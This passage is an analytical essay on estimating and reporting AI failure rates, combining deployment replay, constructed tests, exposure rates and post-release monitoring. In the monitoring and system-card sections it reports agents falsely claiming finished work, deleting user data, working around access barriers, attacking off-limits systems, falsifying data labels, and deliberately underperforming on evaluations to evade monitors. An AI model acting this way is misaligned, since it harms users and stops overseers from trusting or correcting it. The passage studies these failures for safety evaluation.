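This holds only if no test produced a failure. The limit is the largest value because all the undetected failures could be in the kind of situation with the fewest tests relative to its importance. If one of the 20 kinds had only 30 tests, the limit would rise from 100 failures to 1,000. A tester who expects no failures should therefore divide the tests in proportion to how often each kind occurs and how much harm a failure would do.

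### Adding the common failures

The tester adds the estimate from ordinary traffic to the same sum. Suppose the tester estimates from a replay that the model falsely claims to have finished work in 250 of every 100,000 conversations, or 2.5 million times a month, and that each case costs the user about $1. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the typical error in OpenAI's replays, the monthly cost is between $1.7 million and $3.8 million. If a lost database costs $100,000, the rare failures add between nothing and $10 million, for a total between $1.7 million and $13.8 million. The tester has to exclude the database situations from the ordinary-traffic estimate to avoid counting them twice.

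The first range reflects a typical forecasting error, so the true value will often be outside it, while the upper end of the second range is a 95% limit.

A single expected value would also require a best estimate of the database failure rate, and 300 tests without a failure don't determine one. If the tester treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing, the expected failure rate after the tests is 0.33%, or 33 lost databases a month. Williams and colleagues avoid forecasts of zero by adding half a failure to each count and one case to each sample, which gives 0.17%, or 17 lost databases. The expected cost is $3.3 million under the first rule and $1.7 million under the second, and the test results can't show which rule is right.

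### When nobody knows the exposure rate

An assistant that can't pay invoices yet has never had to decide whether to pay a fraudulent one. If it passes 300 constructed tests of this decision, the developer can report the conditional rate alone: the assistant pays fewer than 1% of such invoices. Or the developer can show what that would mean at several assumed exposure rates. With a billion conversations a month, the results are:

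| Assumed exposure rate | Fraudulent invoices a month | Upper limit on payments a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The developer can also work backwards from the number of wrong payments it will tolerate. If the limit is ten a month, the tests support a launch in which the assistant receives up to 1,000 fraudulent invoices a month. After launch, the developer can use fraud reports and spot checks to estimate how many fraudulent invoices the assistant receives, and can limit the feature's use until more tests have been run.

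Qi and colleagues suggest combining deployment logs with incident reports, collections of red-team attacks and expert judgement to decide how relevant each kind of situation is and how serious a failure would be. For a new feature, experts could narrow the range in the table by looking at how often human clerks receive fraudulent invoices. Reporting only one row would be misleading, since the result would depend almost entirely on the assumption behind it.

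### Which forecasts can developers check after release?

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts for GPT-5.4 because even the rarest of their 20 categories appeared about 15 times in 700,000 real conversations.

A sample of that size is too small to check a forecast of one failure in 10 million conversations, because it would probably contain no failures. Even if failures were ten times as common, the sample would have a 50% chance of containing none. Grading all billion conversations in a month would help only if the grader were extremely accurate. With one false alarm per 100,000 conversations, the grader would raise about 10,000 false alarms, while the forecast rate implies only 100 real failures.

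The two rates are easier to check separately. In the database example, about 330 dangerous situations should occur on the first day, so the developer can soon tell whether the exposure rate was right. Reviewers can then examine what the model did in each one. If it misbehaves in 1% of them, reviewers will probably find a few failures that day, but by then some users will have lost their databases.

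Waiting to see what happens doesn't work as a check on forecasts of the worst outcomes. Suppose a developer forecasts a 1% chance per year of some catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one would be 90% if the forecast were right and 60% if the true risk were 5% per year, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the forecast. No model stays in use for that long. And a developer who forecasts a serious risk will usually add safeguards or delay the release, so nobody learns whether the original forecast was right.

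### What monitoring adds

Monitoring after release covers far more cases than any replay. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents. It flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes, caught every incident that employees had reported, and found others they had missed. If a given kind of failure never appears in ten million runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of 1 in 3.3 million, compared with 1 in 18,000 for the Astra replay.

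That limit applies only to failures the monitor would recognise, and OpenAI's monitors may be getting worse at recognising them. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, but it found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI expects a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, but subtle sabotage can look like an honest mistake.

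Monitoring can also find failures that nobody has listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used a reasoning model to search millions of past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's mood got worse. The model then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and OpenAI grouped the results to find common problems. Conversations where the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

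In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user then reported losing all their data. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's reaction. A replay that stops after the model's answer would not include that reaction.

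In a check that used only the conversations, the method detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. Sheahan also tested several models as judges on a set of real and red-team conversations that contained more problems than usual. GPT-5 found problems more reliably than the older o3 and o1, and its severity scores were closer to those of human experts.

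However, a twofold increase is a fairly weak signal. If 1% of other conversations contain a violation, about 98% of those where the user's mood got worse won't. The method also depends on the user reacting. Users won't react to damage they haven't noticed, and someone the model wrongly reassured may leave happy. In one case the search caught a possible scam only because the messages the user wanted rewritten mentioned distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

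The developer can't estimate a failure rate from conversations found this way, but once it knows about a new kind of failure, it can measure how often that failure occurs in a uniform sample. It can also write scenarios in which the same mistake would do more damage, such as an ambiguous request to delete rows from a hospital's records.

Developers have begun to publish some of what they find. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports are useful for writing new tests, but readers can calculate a failure rate from them only if the developer also states how many runs it searched and how many failures it found.

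### How developers report the two kinds of evidence

OpenAI compares replay with traditional tests in four respects:

| | Traditional tests | Deployment Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Better for rare but severe risks | Better for the range of risks likely to appear in real traffic |
| Representativeness | Target past or predicted risks, however rare | Represents risks above a certain frequency in current traffic |
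| Evaluation awareness | May contain obvious signs of a test, unless built from real usage | Realistic context seems to reduce awareness considerably |
| Effort | Much manual work for each set of prompts | One-time cost of building the system, then reuse of logs and graders |

The paper calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" red-teaming and targeted analysis of rare risks. The comparison doesn't include a way to combine results from these approaches.

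The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports both kinds of evidence in the same chapter. The table below includes some of the results. The data-label test is by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: serious flags in 54,218 Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Constructed: works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Constructed: attacks an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
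| Constructed: unintended harmful outcome in workplace software, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Constructed: falsifies data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra did better in every row, which is good evidence that it misbehaves less often than Sol in situations like these. But the 0.063% and 19% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of ordinary work by OpenAI's engineers, while the second applies only to agents that have just met a barrier, mostly with little at stake. If agents met such barriers in one task in 100, the 19% rate would mean a workaround in about 0.19% of tasks. OpenAI could use its Codex logs to estimate how often agents actually meet such barriers. Multiplying that rate by 19% and comparing the result with the replay would help show whether the written test was realistic.

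For other tests, the exposure rate is much harder to estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking tasks where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Customers may almost never create this situation, but it arose several times in developers' own evaluations in 2026. The Institute can't yet tell how much the results depend on Astra suspecting a simulation. Apollo thinks its own low rates provide little evidence either way, because Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

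OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the replay and the constructed tests in adjacent sentences but does not combine them into one estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to doing so. It is a kind of safety case (an argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable) and leads to an overall assessment of risk. It states its eight main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely".

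That second claim rests on four arguments, two for "unlikely" and two for "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they are independent, but they support it less if the same problem could undermine several of them. Anthropic lists one possible problem of this kind among its limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Readers may also interpret "very unlikely" differently. If one takes it to mean 1% and another 10%, their estimates of expected harm would differ tenfold.

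In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic's later judgement that misalignment risk remains low for Claude Mythos 5.2. But he calls the company's risk assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have crossed its threshold for biological threats. No developer appears to have published a figure that combines replay, constructed tests and a judgement of harm.

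### One number or several?

Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh all the evidence together, even if the report gives no formula. An explicit total shows how the evidence was weighted. It also lets outsiders replace the developer's harm estimate with their own, and lets the developer commit in advance to a total above which it won't release the model. Qi and colleagues accept a single weighted score when a system's users have clear priorities, for example in a regulated industry where safety matters more than reliability.

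Qi and colleagues oppose using a single score for all purposes. In their experiments with 13 models, two with nearly the same severity-weighted failure rate, Llama-3.1-70B (0.407) and GPT-oss-20B (0.418), had different weaknesses. Llama passed every test of resistance to malicious instructions but only 14% of the safety tests, while GPT-oss passed 60% and 36%. The same two protective measures then reduced the rate to 0.115 for Llama and 0.014 for GPT-oss, a difference no one could have predicted from the original totals alone. They therefore call one system better overall only if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one.

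A total can also improve when one harm falls and another rises. In the earlier example, halving the false claims of finished work would save users about $1.25 million a month, enough to offset 12 more lost databases. Whether that trade is acceptable depends partly on who loses the databases, which a dollar total doesn't include.

It is best to publish the separate figures with the total, then check which of them could change the decision. Suppose the company in the example won't release a model that might cause more than $20 million of harm a month. The model passes if a lost database costs $100,000, which makes the upper estimate $13.8 million, but fails if it costs $500,000, which raises the estimate to $53.8 million. The company then has to settle on the cost of a lost database or run about 1,000 tests instead of 300. If the model passed them all, the upper estimate would be below $20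 million even at $500,000 per database.
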